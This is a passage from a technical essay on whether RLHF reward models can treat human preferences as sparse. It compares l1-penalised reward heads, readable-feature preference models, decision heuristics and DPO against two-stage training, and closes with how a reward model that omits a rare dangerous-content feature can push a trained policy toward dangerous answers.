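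The growth in selected weights should come mainly from real effects that were too small to detect at 800 comparisons but become detectable at 3,200, where the noise is half as large. Noise itself should account for about the same number of selected weights at either sample size, because the penalty and the noise both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If a reward had a few large weights and no small ones, the count would level off once the analyst had found them. Two sample sizes can't show where the growth would stop, but they suggest that the reward has many modest weights when written in hidden units. We would expect this if single units respond to several unrelated things.

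Reduced overfitting is a simpler explanation for the accuracy gain than sparsity. An unpenalised head overfits when it has more weights than comparisons, and even with 3,200 comparisons there are fewer than two per weight. Almost any method that keeps the weights small should help here, and the baseline did little to shrink them. Yao and colleagues list a weight decay of 0.1 for their language-model runs, which acts like a penalty on the squared weights. But at their learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the usual form of weight decay shrinks each weight by only one part in a million per step, or about 0.5% over a full pass through rm-static with Llama-3.2-1B.

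A baseline with a well-tuned squared penalty would show how much of the gain comes from shrinkage alone. Another check would be to rotate the hidden states at random, retune the $\ell_1$ penalty on validation data and see whether the gain remains. Random rotation destroys any sparsity in the weights, so any gain that remained couldn't depend on sparsity.

### Short lists of readable features

Other researchers start with human-readable features and ask how few they need. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) prompts a language model to score each response on thirteen qualities, including factuality, readability, bias and repetition. It adds response length and combines the scores with regularised logistic regression, so the reward has only fourteen weights.

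The baseline was a standard reward model fine-tuned from Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Each reward model picked the best of sixteen responses, and Claude 2 judged whether the pick was better than a random response from the same sixteen. On HH-RLHF, the feature model's picks won 74% of the time when Flan-T5-XL scored its fourteen features, compared with 59% for the standard model. On SHP, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error. When GPT-3.5 scored the features instead, the feature model's picks won 81% of the time on HH-RLHF and 67% on SHP.

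The fourteen weights were also easier to estimate. When Go and colleagues trained two copies of each reward model on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, the two feature models agreed with each other much more closely than the two standard models did.

However, one of the thirteen qualities was helpfulness, which is close to what the labellers were asked to judge. A language model's helpfulness score may combine dozens of simpler attributes, and GPT-3.5 had already learned from human feedback what people tend to find helpful. An analyst can always make $k$ smaller by choosing more complicated features. The result therefore shows that a short list of features can work, but not how many basic properties of a response people care about.

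*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon et al., 2025) varied the length of the feature list. GPT-4o proposed features by comparing texts, and a selection step kept those that best helped another language model predict the wording of 1,000 preferred responses. GPT-4 then rated responses on each feature from 1 to 10.

| Features | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 automatic | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% | 65.8% |
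| 50 automatic | 68.1% | 67.9% |
| 14 chosen by Go and colleagues | 68.9% | 65.9% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Five features gave 75% of the improvement over guessing that fifty gave on HH-RLHF, and 66% on SHP, but accuracy was still rising at the end of the list. The selection step did not use the preference labels, so accuracy might rise faster and level off sooner with features chosen to predict preferences. The fourteen hand-picked features already predicted preferences better than the fifty automatic ones on HH-RLHF.

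Bravansky and colleagues compared these accuracies only with those of the hand-picked features, not with that of a full reward model. For a rough comparison, the unpenalised Llama-3.2-3B of Yao and colleagues reached 68.4% on rm-static, which comes from the same source as HH-RLHF, and 66.5% on SHP. Fifty rated features give about the same accuracy, although the test pairs differ and GPT-4 reads text far better than a 3-billion-parameter model.

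### How much accuracy does a short list keep?

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) converted each response into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair of responses. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder with only 32 features on these differences, without using the preference labels. About four features are active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a logistic regression predicted the labels from the features.

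The table gives the area under the curve, for which guessing scores 0.5. The reward model is a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. The last column gives the 32 features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Dataset | 32 features | Whole embedding | Reward model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
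| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (SHP) | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

A linear model on the whole embedding keeps 77% of the reward model's improvement, so most of the 33% that the short list loses is lost before anyone reduces the number of features. Movva and colleagues suggest that response embeddings miss information such as whether an answer is correct for its prompt. Going from 1,536 numbers to 32 features loses the remaining ten percentage points. This second loss is negligible on PRISM and much larger on HH-RLHF and Reddit.

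They also tried dictionaries of 16, 64 and 128 features and found that going beyond 32 didn't improve prediction. The whole embedding still predicts better, so this result doesn't show that preferences depend on only 32 features. The missing signal may lie in small differences that an autoencoder with about four active features per pair leaves out.

The study gives a rough lower limit on the number of relevant features. For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues ran a joint regression on the ten features with the strongest individual effects. Between eight and ten features remained statistically significant in each dataset, for a total of 47 out of 50. This is hard to reconcile with a reward that depends on only two or three features.

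The effects also range gradually from large to small. On LMArena, a site where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, Markdown formatting raises it by 19, and claiming to be able to generate images lowers it by 3. A few strong preferences followed by many weaker ones would fit these numbers better than a clean split between relevant and irrelevant features.

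Two choices in the study probably make the list shorter than a general reward model would need. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the features rarely had to capture correctness. They also trained a separate dictionary for each dataset, and most of the preferences they found were specific to one dataset. Flippant jokes, for example, raise a response's chance of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on all these datasets would need the features from every list and some way to weight jokes differently in different contexts.

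Strictly speaking, these models are small rather than sparse, because the features were chosen in advance and the regression estimated a weight for every one. With $d=32$ and 5,000 comparisons, $d/n$ is 0.0064, a third of the sparse rate for twenty hidden units out of 2,048. A developer satisfied with such a short list of features doesn't need an $\ell_1$ penalty, but more labels won't recover preferences that the 32 features can't express.

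Large dictionaries give less direct evidence. SparseRM selected 256 features and SARM did no feature selection, so neither measures how many features a reward needs. Even on TruthfulQA, where truthfulness is the main criterion, Liu and colleagues linked only four of the ten most prominent features directly to judging whether a statement is correct.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter that adjusts dictionary features inside a frozen language model so that it favours preferred responses. With an $\ell_1$ penalty on the adjustments, the adapter changed an average of 95 features at a time in Gemma-2-2B and 58 in Gemma-2-9B. It can adjust different features for different words, so the total could be far higher. In the smaller model, switching off the adjustments to style and formatting features raised the training loss from 2.58 to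 5.12, while switching off those to ethics, safety and honesty features raised it only to 2.63. But a reward model chose which responses counted as preferred, so the result may reflect that model's preferences more than people's.

### One reason, several reasons or equal weights

Psychologists have long argued that people can decide well with very little information. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), Gigerenzer and Goldstein studied a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two German cities is larger, the rule checks cues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is the national capital or has a major-league football team. It bases the guess only on the first cue on which the cities differ. In their simulations, this rule matched or beat methods that combined all the cues, including multiple regression.

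A person who uses one reason per choice can still have a reward with many non-zero weights. For example, nine yes-or-no cues could have weights of $\frac12,\frac14,\frac18$ and so on. Each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones, so the first cue that differs decides which option has the higher score. This linear reward reproduces take-the-best exactly, but all nine of its weights are non-zero, so $k=9$.

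An estimator could still treat this nine-weight reward as sparse. If two options differ on each cue half the time, independently of the other cues, the first four cues settle 94% of the choices and account for 99.6% of the variance in the reward gap. Dropping the other five weights would add very little to the empirical error. So research on one-reason decisions supports *approximate* sparsity, at least for people whose weights fall this steeply from one reason to the next. However, the simulations concerned facts about cities, not preferences between long texts.

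In economists' choice surveys, people choose between options described by a few attributes, such as the time and cost of a journey. Many respondents report ignoring at least one attribute. When Hensher, Rose and Greene set an attribute's weight to zero for the commuters who said they had ignored it, the estimated value of travel time changed (*The implications on willingness to pay of respondents ignoring specific attributes*, 2005).

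These zeros describe individual people's preferences. If a different 20% of respondents ignores each of five attributes, every respondent uses four, but a model of the whole group needs all five. Likewise, a single reward model for many labellers can depend on more features than any one labeller does. The surveys also present only a handful of attributes, which the researchers picked because they expected them to matter, so people ignoring one or two is weak evidence about how many they would ignore in a list of thousands.

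In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued for using many predictors with almost no fitting. In tasks such as forecasting how well graduate students would do, he put the predictors on a common scale, gave them equal weight and chose only whether each should raise or lower the prediction. These models predicted better than expert judges and often did about as well as regression models fitted to limited data.

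At first sight, this contradicts the case for one good reason. But correlated features can make both methods work. Suppose a reward puts equal weights on ten features, each with a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with every other. A model that uses only three of them explains

$$\frac{(3\times5.5)^2}{6\times55}\approx 82\%$$

of the variance in the reward gap. The numerator is the squared covariance between the sum of three features and the sum of all ten, and the denominator is the product of their variances. If the features were uncorrelated, three of them would explain only 30%.

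The formula is symmetric, so if the reward depends on only three of the ten features, equal weights on all ten explain the same 82%. High accuracy from either a short list or equal weights therefore doesn't show how many features people care about. The readable-feature studies have this problem too, because qualities such as clarity, detail and helpfulness tend to occur together.

### Letting the data choose between sparse and dense

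The $\ell_1$ penalty can't settle the question, since it tends to return a short list whether or not the truth is sparse. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri proposed a fairer test in *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2021). They use a Bayesian model in which each weight has a probability $q$ of being non-zero:

$$\theta_j\sim\begin{cases}\mathcal N(0,\tau^2)&\text{with probability }q,\\ 0&\text{with probability }1-q.\end{cases}$$

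A small $q$ means a sparse model, and a $q$ near 1 means almost every feature matters. The typical size of the non-zero weights, $\tau$, is also unknown. If the analyst fixed $\tau$ at a large value, the model could treat each feature only as important or irrelevant, and it would set many small but real weights to zero. Estimating $q$ and $\tau$ together also allows for a model with many small weights.

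The prior must favor neither sparse nor dense models. For a fixed $\tau$, a model with more non-zero weights predicts more variation in the outcome, which could count against it for reasons unrelated to sparsity. Giannone and colleagues therefore place their prior on $q$ and on the share of variation that the features explain, and derive $\tau$ from both. Dense models then get smaller weights, so sparse and dense models can explain the same share of variation under the prior. The analyst then updates the prior with the data to see which values of $q$ remain plausible.

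The method was applied to six datasets from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics. In most cases, the data supported a wide range of models, often with many predictors in each, rather than one short list of predictors.

None of the preference studies above ran this test, and there may be no published application to comparisons of language-model responses. Adapting it would mainly require replacing the model's Gaussian noise with Bradley–Terry choices. A rough calculation suggests that ordinary preference datasets are large enough, at least when the features are uncorrelated. If each feature has a mean square of 1 and the typical reward gap is also 1, twenty equal weights would be 0.22 each, while 2,048 equal weights would be 0.022 each. With 5,000 comparisons, the noise in each estimated weight is about 0.03, which is too large to detect a single weight of 0.022.

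The full set of estimates would still look very different in the two cases. In the sparse case, twenty estimates would lie around 0.22, about seven standard deviations from zero, and the rest would look like noise. In the dense case, the largest of the 2,048 estimates would be about 0.13, but the estimates would be spread about a quarter more widely than they would be from noise alone.

Real hidden units are correlated, so many different sets of features can explain the same choices, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart. The answer would also apply only to the coordinates tested. Preferences that are dense in hidden units could still be sparse in a learned dictionary, so a developer would have to run the test on both.

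## Does a better reward estimate give a better policy?

The empirical error measures how well a reward model predicts reward gaps on the pairs that labellers compared. Developers train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, and these may be very different from the responses labellers compared. In the four-feature example, the comparison did not determine the weight on headings. If the estimate made this weight large, a language model trained on it would fill its responses with headings, although labellers don't care about them.

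### Coverage

A policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and a language model is one example. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true reward and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest estimated reward, and let $u$ be the average features of $\pi^*$ minus those of $\hat\pi$. The estimated reward of $\hat\pi$ is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$, so $\langle\hat\theta,u\rangle\le0$. With $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$, the true reward that the developer loses is then

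$$\langle\theta^*,u\rangle\ \le\ -\langle\Delta,u\rangle\ \le\ \sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta}\ \sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}.$$

The first factor is the square root of the empirical error. The second depends on coverage, which is how much the compared pairs vary in the direction that separates the two policies. In the earlier example of length and detail, the variance is 1.98 in the direction $(1,1)$ and 0.02 in the direction $(1,-1)$. If $u$ has length 1 and the empirical error is 0.01, the bound on the lost reward is 0.07 when $u$ points in the first direction and 0.71 when it points in the second.

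*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage in the direction that the comparisons cover least. Its coefficient is $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the coefficient finite when there are fewer comparisons than features.

Sparsity makes this requirement weaker. Under the restricted eigenvalue condition, the error of the $\ell_1$-regularised estimator lies in a cone, where $\|\Delta\|_1\le4\sqrt{k/\kappa}\,\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta}$. The lost reward is therefore at most

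$$4\sqrt{\frac{k}{\kappa}}\ \|u\|_\infty\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta},$$

where $\|u\|_\infty$ is the largest difference between the policies on any single feature. For $k=20$ and $\kappa=1$, the multiplier on the typical error is about 18 if no feature differs by more than 1. Without sparsity, it can reach $\sqrt{2{,}048}\approx45$ even when the features are uncorrelated with a mean square of 1. The sparse bound also holds with fewer comparisons than features, provided the restricted eigenvalue condition does.

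### Pessimism

Optimisation makes poor coverage more harmful because it favours responses whose rewards the model overestimates. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four possible responses. Labellers compare the first two many times but the second and third only once, so one feature is estimated from a single answer. That answer has at least a 26% chance of contradicting the true preference. When it does, a policy based on the maximum likelihood estimate chooses a bad response at least half the time, losing at least 1 in reward. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1, however many more times labellers compare the first two.

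Pessimism avoids this by judging each policy by the lowest reward that is consistent with the data. Suppose the empirical error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ with high probability. Comparisons reveal only reward gaps, so let $z$ be the average features of a policy minus those of some fixed baseline. The lowest plausible gap between them is

$$\langle\hat\theta,z\rangle-\varepsilon\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}.$$

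The penalty is large in directions that the data cover poorly, so moving in such a direction raises a policy's score only if the estimated benefit exceeds the uncertainty. If $z^*$ is the value of $z$ for the best policy, the policy with the highest pessimistic score loses at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{z^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}z^*}$. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy, not every policy that a bad estimate might favour. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the data do cover the best policy, and the pessimistic policy's loss goes to zero.

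A smaller estimation error allows a smaller penalty. Ignoring constants, the typical error in the running example is 0.64 at the rate $d/n$ and 0.14 at the sparse minimax rate, $k\log(d/k)/n$. But the constants in the published theorems are so large that a penalty based on them would usually exceed any estimated benefit.

### What a KL penalty changes

Developers more often restrain the policy by penalising its distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model before reinforcement learning. They maximise the average reward minus $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a reward $r$, the best policy is

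$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\eta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This penalty depends on how unusual a response is for the reference policy, not on which features the comparisons cover. Nika and colleagues note that poor coverage therefore remains a problem for training with a KL penalty.

With the penalty included, a policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best possible value by exactly $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is now the best policy for the penalised objective. If the reward errors are small compared with $\eta$, this is about

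$$\frac{1}{4\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{A,B\sim\hat\pi}\left[\left(\text{error in the reward gap between }A\text{ and }B\right)^2\right].$$

The average has the same form as the empirical error, but the pairs come from the trained policy instead of the dataset. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the gradient of the policy's value.

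If the compared pairs resemble what the trained policy writes, a better reward estimate gives a proportionally better policy. With $\eta=0.2$, a typical error of 0.1 in a reward gap reduces the policy's performance by about 0.0125, and halving the error cuts that loss to about 0.003. A weaker KL penalty increases the loss from the same errors. It also moves the policy further from the reference policy, so the compared pairs may no longer resemble what the policy writes.

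### When DPO learns the same weights

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$r(y)=\eta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\eta\log Z.$$

The last term is the same for any two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO puts the remaining log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy so that its implied rewards fit the labellers' choices. Two-stage learning instead fits a reward model first and then optimises a policy against it.

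Suppose a policy picks a whole response in one step, with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle/\eta}$. Its implied reward gap is $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, the same as for a linear reward model. Fitting the policy directly and fitting the reward model first therefore minimise the same loss over the same weights and produce the same policy, so neither method has a statistical advantage. An $\ell_1$ penalty on $\theta$ would also affect both in the same way.

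In this setting, Nika and colleagues show that the lost reward is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for two-stage learning and $d_P/(\eta n)$ for DPO, where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of reward and policy features. These rates leave out the coverage coefficients and the loss from the KL penalty. The different powers of $n$ must come from the analysis, because both methods give the same policy when the features are the same and the limits on the weights don't bind. The dependence on dimension is more informative, because two-stage learning can have an advantage when the reward needs fewer features than the policy.

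### When one of the models is too limited

The two methods can differ even with unlimited data. Shi and colleagues use an example with three responses. The first two have a reward of 1. The third has a reward of 0, and its features lie halfway between those of the first two. The reference policy chooses each response a third of the time.

Suppose the policy must be log-linear in these features. To match the labellers' choices, DPO has to give the two good responses equal probability. This forces it to give the third response the same probability, so its average reward is $2/3$. An unrestricted reward model learns the correct rewards, and with a small $\eta$ the second stage can move nearly all the probability to one of the good responses.

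The advantage reverses if the reward model is linear in these features and the policy is unrestricted. The best-fitting reward model then gives all three responses the same score, so the policy stays at the reference, while DPO finds the best policy.

They found the same pattern with GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. Two-stage learning did better when it used the true reward and they froze the first half of the policy's layers. DPO with freshly sampled pairs did better when the policy was unrestricted and they trained only the reward model's head and last block.

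### Why a sparse reward can need a dense policy

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a policy has to choose early tokens with later ones in mind. Suppose a response has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, with reward $r_1(a)+r_2(a,b)$. Adding up the best policy's probabilities over every possible second token gives the probability of the first:

$$\pi^*(a)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{(r_1(a)+v(a))/\eta},\qquad v(a)=\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|a)}\left[e^{r_2(a,b)/\eta}\right].$$

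The function $v$, called the soft value, measures how good the continuations after $a$ are likely to be, with extra weight on the best ones.

For example, let $\eta=1$ and suppose the first token has no reward. After token X, the second token has a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability under the reference policy. After token Y, its reward is always 1. The soft values are 1.43 for X and 1 for Y, so if the reference policy chooses X and Y equally often, the best policy chooses X 61% of the time. A reward model can give both first tokens a score of zero, but the policy has to learn to choose X more often.

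Shi and colleagues built a task in which this requirement destroys sparsity. Each first token has a vector of $d$ features, $\psi(a)$, and each pair of tokens has another, $\psi(a,b)$. The reward is

$$\frac{r^*(a,b)}{\eta}=\langle s,\psi(a)\rangle+\psi_1(a,b),\qquad \psi_1(a,b)=\psi_1(b)+\langle w,\psi(a)\rangle,$$

where $\psi_1$ is the first entry of $\psi$. The vector $s$ has only $k$ non-zero entries, while $w$ can have $d$. The weight vector for the second token, $e_1=(1,0,\ldots,0)$, is as sparse as possible.

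If the reference policy's second token doesn't depend on its first, the soft value is

$$\frac{v(a)}{\eta}=\log\mathbb{E}_b\left[e^{\psi_1(b)+\langle w,\psi(a)\rangle}\right]=\langle w,\psi(a)\rangle+\text{constant}.$$

The best policy's first-token weights are therefore $s+w$, while the reward model's are $s$. In the running example, the reward model has 20 non-zero first-token weights and the policy can have 2,048.

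Their Theorem 10 turns this difference into a difference in estimation error. The table gives the rates, without constants, for $k=20$ and $d=2{,}048$.

| Method | Order of the empirical error | Value at $n=d^2\approx4.2$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, $\ell_0$-constrained | $k\log d/n$ | 0.00004 |
| Reward model, $\ell_1$-regularised | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.006 |
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.0005 |

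For DPO, maximum likelihood achieves the rate $d/n$, and the theorem also gives a lower bound of the same order.

### How far the result reaches

Like the earlier lower bound without sparsity, the lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, or about 4 million comparisons here. The formal version assumes that every eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is of order $1/d$ and has an extra factor of $\log d$, which raises the requirement to about 32 million. The theorem therefore doesn't show that DPO does worse with the 5,000 comparisons in the running example.

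The published guarantee for the practical $\ell_1$-regularised estimator doesn't establish an advantage over DPO at any sample size. In the running example, the slow rate is below $d/n$ only up to about 27,500 comparisons, and the lower bound doesn't apply to samples that small. But the eigenvalue assumption also implies the restricted eigenvalue condition once we rescale the features. The fast rate derived earlier should then apply, so the $\ell_1$-regularised estimator should also have an error of order $k\log d/n$, about a thirteenth of DPO's.

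A more basic limitation is how much the theorem gives the reward model in advance. Both methods receive the correct second-token weights, and every response in the dataset repeats its first token. Labellers therefore choose between $aa$ and $a'a'$, with a reward gap of

$$\eta\,\langle s+w+e_1,\ \psi(a)-\psi(a')\rangle.$$

This reward is dense as a function of the first token's features. The reward model can still learn it from little data because the second-token features already contain $\langle w,\psi(a)\rangle$ with a known weight, leaving only $s$ to estimate. In the policy, $\langle w,\psi(a)\rangle$ is the same for every second token that could follow $a$, so it cancels from the second token's probabilities, and DPO has to put $w$ into the first-token weights instead.

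However, an analyst who knows the features and the reference policy can calculate the soft value, and hence $w$. DPO could then penalise $\|\theta-w\|_1$ instead of $\|\theta\|_1$, and would need to learn only the sparse part from labels. The lower bound excludes this estimator because it assumes that $w$ is unknown. Shi and colleagues use a penalty of this form, measured from a known vector, to analyse the reward model.

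For a long response, calculating the soft value exactly would require summing over all possible continuations. Two-stage learning avoids that sum by sampling responses during reinforcement learning, which takes computing time but no additional human comparisons. This is a plausible reason for two-stage learning to need fewer labels than ordinary DPO.

The proof doesn't extend to three or more tokens, although Shi and colleagues expect the same intuition to hold. How often the soft value is dense in real language is an empirical question. If $w$ were zero in their task, the policy's weights would be as sparse as the reward's.

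### From reward error to policy loss in the two-token task

Theorem 11 bounds how far each policy falls short of the best value. For two-stage learning with the $\ell_0$-constrained estimator, the bound is of order

$$\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from coverage, because the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is of order $1/d$. The bound therefore still depends on the number of features, even when the reward is sparse. Ignoring constants, it falls to 0.1 only at about 31 million comparisons, compared with 420 million for the corresponding DPO bound, $\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{d/n}$.

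DPO's lower bound, of order $d^2/n$, falls faster than the two-stage upper bound as $n$ grows. The two bounds cross at about 56 million comparisons, after which they no longer show that two-stage learning is better. The published bound for the $\ell_1$-regularised estimator is of order $\sqrt d\,(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$ and never shows an advantage for two-stage learning in the range where the lower bound applies.

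The square root makes the two-stage bound weaker than it needs to be. If the reward weights have error $\Delta$ and features have length at most $L$, the loss $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is at most $L^2\|\Delta\|_2^2/(2\eta)$. Since $\|\Delta\|_2^2$ is at most of order $d$ times the empirical error, the loss is at most of order $d\,k\log d/n$. This is about a thirteenth of DPO's lower bound at every sample size where that bound applies.

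A factor of $d$ remains because the bound covers the worst possible vocabulary. The DPO lower bound uses a vocabulary chosen after the estimation error is known, with nearly all the tokens pointing in the direction of that error, whereas a real vocabulary is fixed in advance. If the policy's responses vary in the same way as the compared pairs, the loss is about $1/(4\eta)$ times the average squared error in a reward gap, without the factor of $d$.

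### A comparison on real preferences

Shi and colleagues also tested data efficiency with GPT-2 Large on PKU-SafeRLHF. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 question-and-answer examples, then started both DPO and a reward model with a linear head from it. They trained each method on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labelled for either the better or the safer response, with three random seeds. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model did better than the reward implied by DPO on both kinds of label.

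The experiment compares data efficiency, but it trained the reward model without an $\ell_1$ penalty and did not measure how many of its weights mattered. Both methods used the same training settings, which were not extensively tuned and may have suited the reward model better. A closer test of the theory would be to freeze the network, fit the reward head with and without an $\ell_1$ penalty, and check whether the penalty increases the reward model's advantage over DPO.

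This test didn't train a policy on the reward either. For evidence about policies, Shi and colleagues cite earlier experiments on larger models. Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that two-stage training could beat DPO when the reward model was good. In the original 2023 DPO paper, DPO did better, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a weak reward model.

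## What happens if preferences depend on many features?

A sparse estimator makes two kinds of error. It estimates the weights it keeps with some noise, and it sets other weights to zero that may not be zero in reality. Take the idealised running example, with uncorrelated features of mean square 1 and weak preferences, where the noise in each weight has a variance of $4/n$. If the analyst keeps only the features in a set $S$, chosen in advance, and fits them without a penalty, the expected empirical error is about

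$$\frac{4|S|}{n}+\sum_{j\notin S}(\theta^*_j)^2.$$

The first term is estimation error, which shrinks with more labels. The second is bias from omitted features, which stays the same until the analyst adds features to $S$. At 5,000 comparisons, estimating a weight adds 0.0008 to the error, so dropping a feature reduces the total error whenever its weight is below 0.028, even if the feature does affect preferences.

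The error from wrongly assuming sparsity depends more on the size of the omitted weights than on their number. Suppose twenty features have weights of 0.2 and the other 2,028 have small non-zero weights. Dropping the small ones adds 0.002 to the error if each is 0.001, 0.20 if each is 0.01, and 0.81 if each is 0.02. Estimating them would add 1.6 in all three cases.

### A bound for approximately sparse weights

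The $\ell_1$-regularised estimator has to find a good set $S$ from the labels. The proof of its fast rate needs only a small change to cover weights that are approximately sparse. Let $S$ be any set of features, and let $\beta\ge2\|g\|_\infty$ as before. The weights outside $S$ no longer vanish, so they add a term to the comparison of penalties:

$$\|\theta^*\|_1-\|\hat\theta\|_1\ \le\ \|\Delta_S\|_1-\|\Delta_{S^c}\|_1+2\|\theta^*_{S^c}\|_1.$$

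It follows that $\|\Delta_{S^c}\|_1\le3\|\Delta_S\|_1+4\|\theta^*_{S^c}\|_1$. If $\|\Delta_S\|_1$ is at least $4\|\theta^*_{S^c}\|_1$, the estimation error lies in a slightly wider cone, with a ratio of 4 instead of 3, and the earlier argument applies. Otherwise the omitted weights limit the error on $S$ directly. In both cases,

$$\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta\ \le\ \frac{9\beta^2|S|}{\gamma^2\kappa}+\frac{16\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta^*_{S^c}\|_1,$$

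where $\kappa$ is the restricted eigenvalue for the wider cone. The bound holds for every $S$ that satisfies the condition, so the analyst gets the benefit of the best one without having to identify it. Choosing the whole support recovers the fast rate, and choosing the empty set recovers the slow rate, up to a constant.

Many small weights add little error if they fall off quickly enough. For example, let the $j$th largest weight be $0.78/j$, which gives the weight vector a length of 1. All 2,048 weights are non-zero, but only six exceed the soft threshold of 0.115 used earlier. Shrinkage and noise in those six add about 0.08 to the error, and setting the rest to zero adds about 0.09. The total is roughly 0.18, compared with 1.6 for unrestricted maximum likelihood.

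### When all the weights are equal

A sparse estimator does worst when the same total length is spread evenly across all 2,048 weights. Each weight is then 0.022, and their absolute values sum to 45. Ignoring constants, the slow rate is $\sqrt{d\ln d/n}\approx1.8$ at 5,000 comparisons, compared with $d/n\approx0.41$ without a sparsity assumption. The $\ell_1$ guarantee is therefore worse than both the dense guarantee and the error of 1 from setting every weight to zero.

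In the idealised case we can estimate the errors themselves, including constants:

| Method | Error at $n=5{,}000$ | Error at $n=50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty, threshold of 4.1 standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Best squared penalty | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Ten times as much data hardly helps the $\ell_1$ estimator at this threshold, because each weight is still smaller than the threshold. The squared penalty does better because it keeps some of the signal from each weight.

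Choosing $\beta$ on held-out comparisons avoids the largest losses, since a penalty close to zero gives nearly the same weights as maximum likelihood. A developer can also try a squared penalty and keep whichever model predicts the held-out comparisons better. The loss is greatest when the developer takes $\beta$ from a theorem without checking alternatives.

### Rare features

A reward model can ignore an important but rare feature and still do well on held-out comparisons. Suppose a feature records whether a response contains dangerous instructions, and its true weight is $-3$. Labellers then prefer the safe response 95% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. If the responses differ on this feature in only 5 of 5,000 pairs, ignoring it adds $9\times0.001=0.009$ to the empirical error. A reward model could therefore reach the running example's target of 0.01 without penalising dangerous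 instructions at all. Its accuracy would fall by about 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice easily.

The $\ell_1$ penalty is likely to drop this feature. Even if all five labels favour the safe response and the analyst rescales the feature to a mean square of 1, the slope of the loss along its weight is about 0.016. The penalty in the running example is 0.029, so the weight stays at zero. Seventeen such pairs, all with the same answer, would be enough to make the weight nonzero.

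Training a policy on this reward model does not discourage dangerous answers and may encourage them. Suppose a dangerous answer to some prompt is more complete, which gives it an estimated advantage of 0.5, and the reference policy produces it 10% of the time. With a KL penalty of $\eta=0.2$, the best policy for the estimated reward produces it 58% of the time. The best policy for the true reward would produce it less than one time in a million.

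*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes another way such an error can do harm. If the reward model scores a bad response above the policy's current average but below the best response, training can stall near the bad response even though it isn't the final optimum.

Developers can deal with a rare feature if they know about it. For dangerous instructions, they could add 100 pairs that differ on that feature, which would increase the dataset by 2% and give the feature a slope well above the penalty. They could also exempt its weight from the penalty. Features that nobody thought to look for are harder to handle.

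### What optimisation does to an omitted attribute

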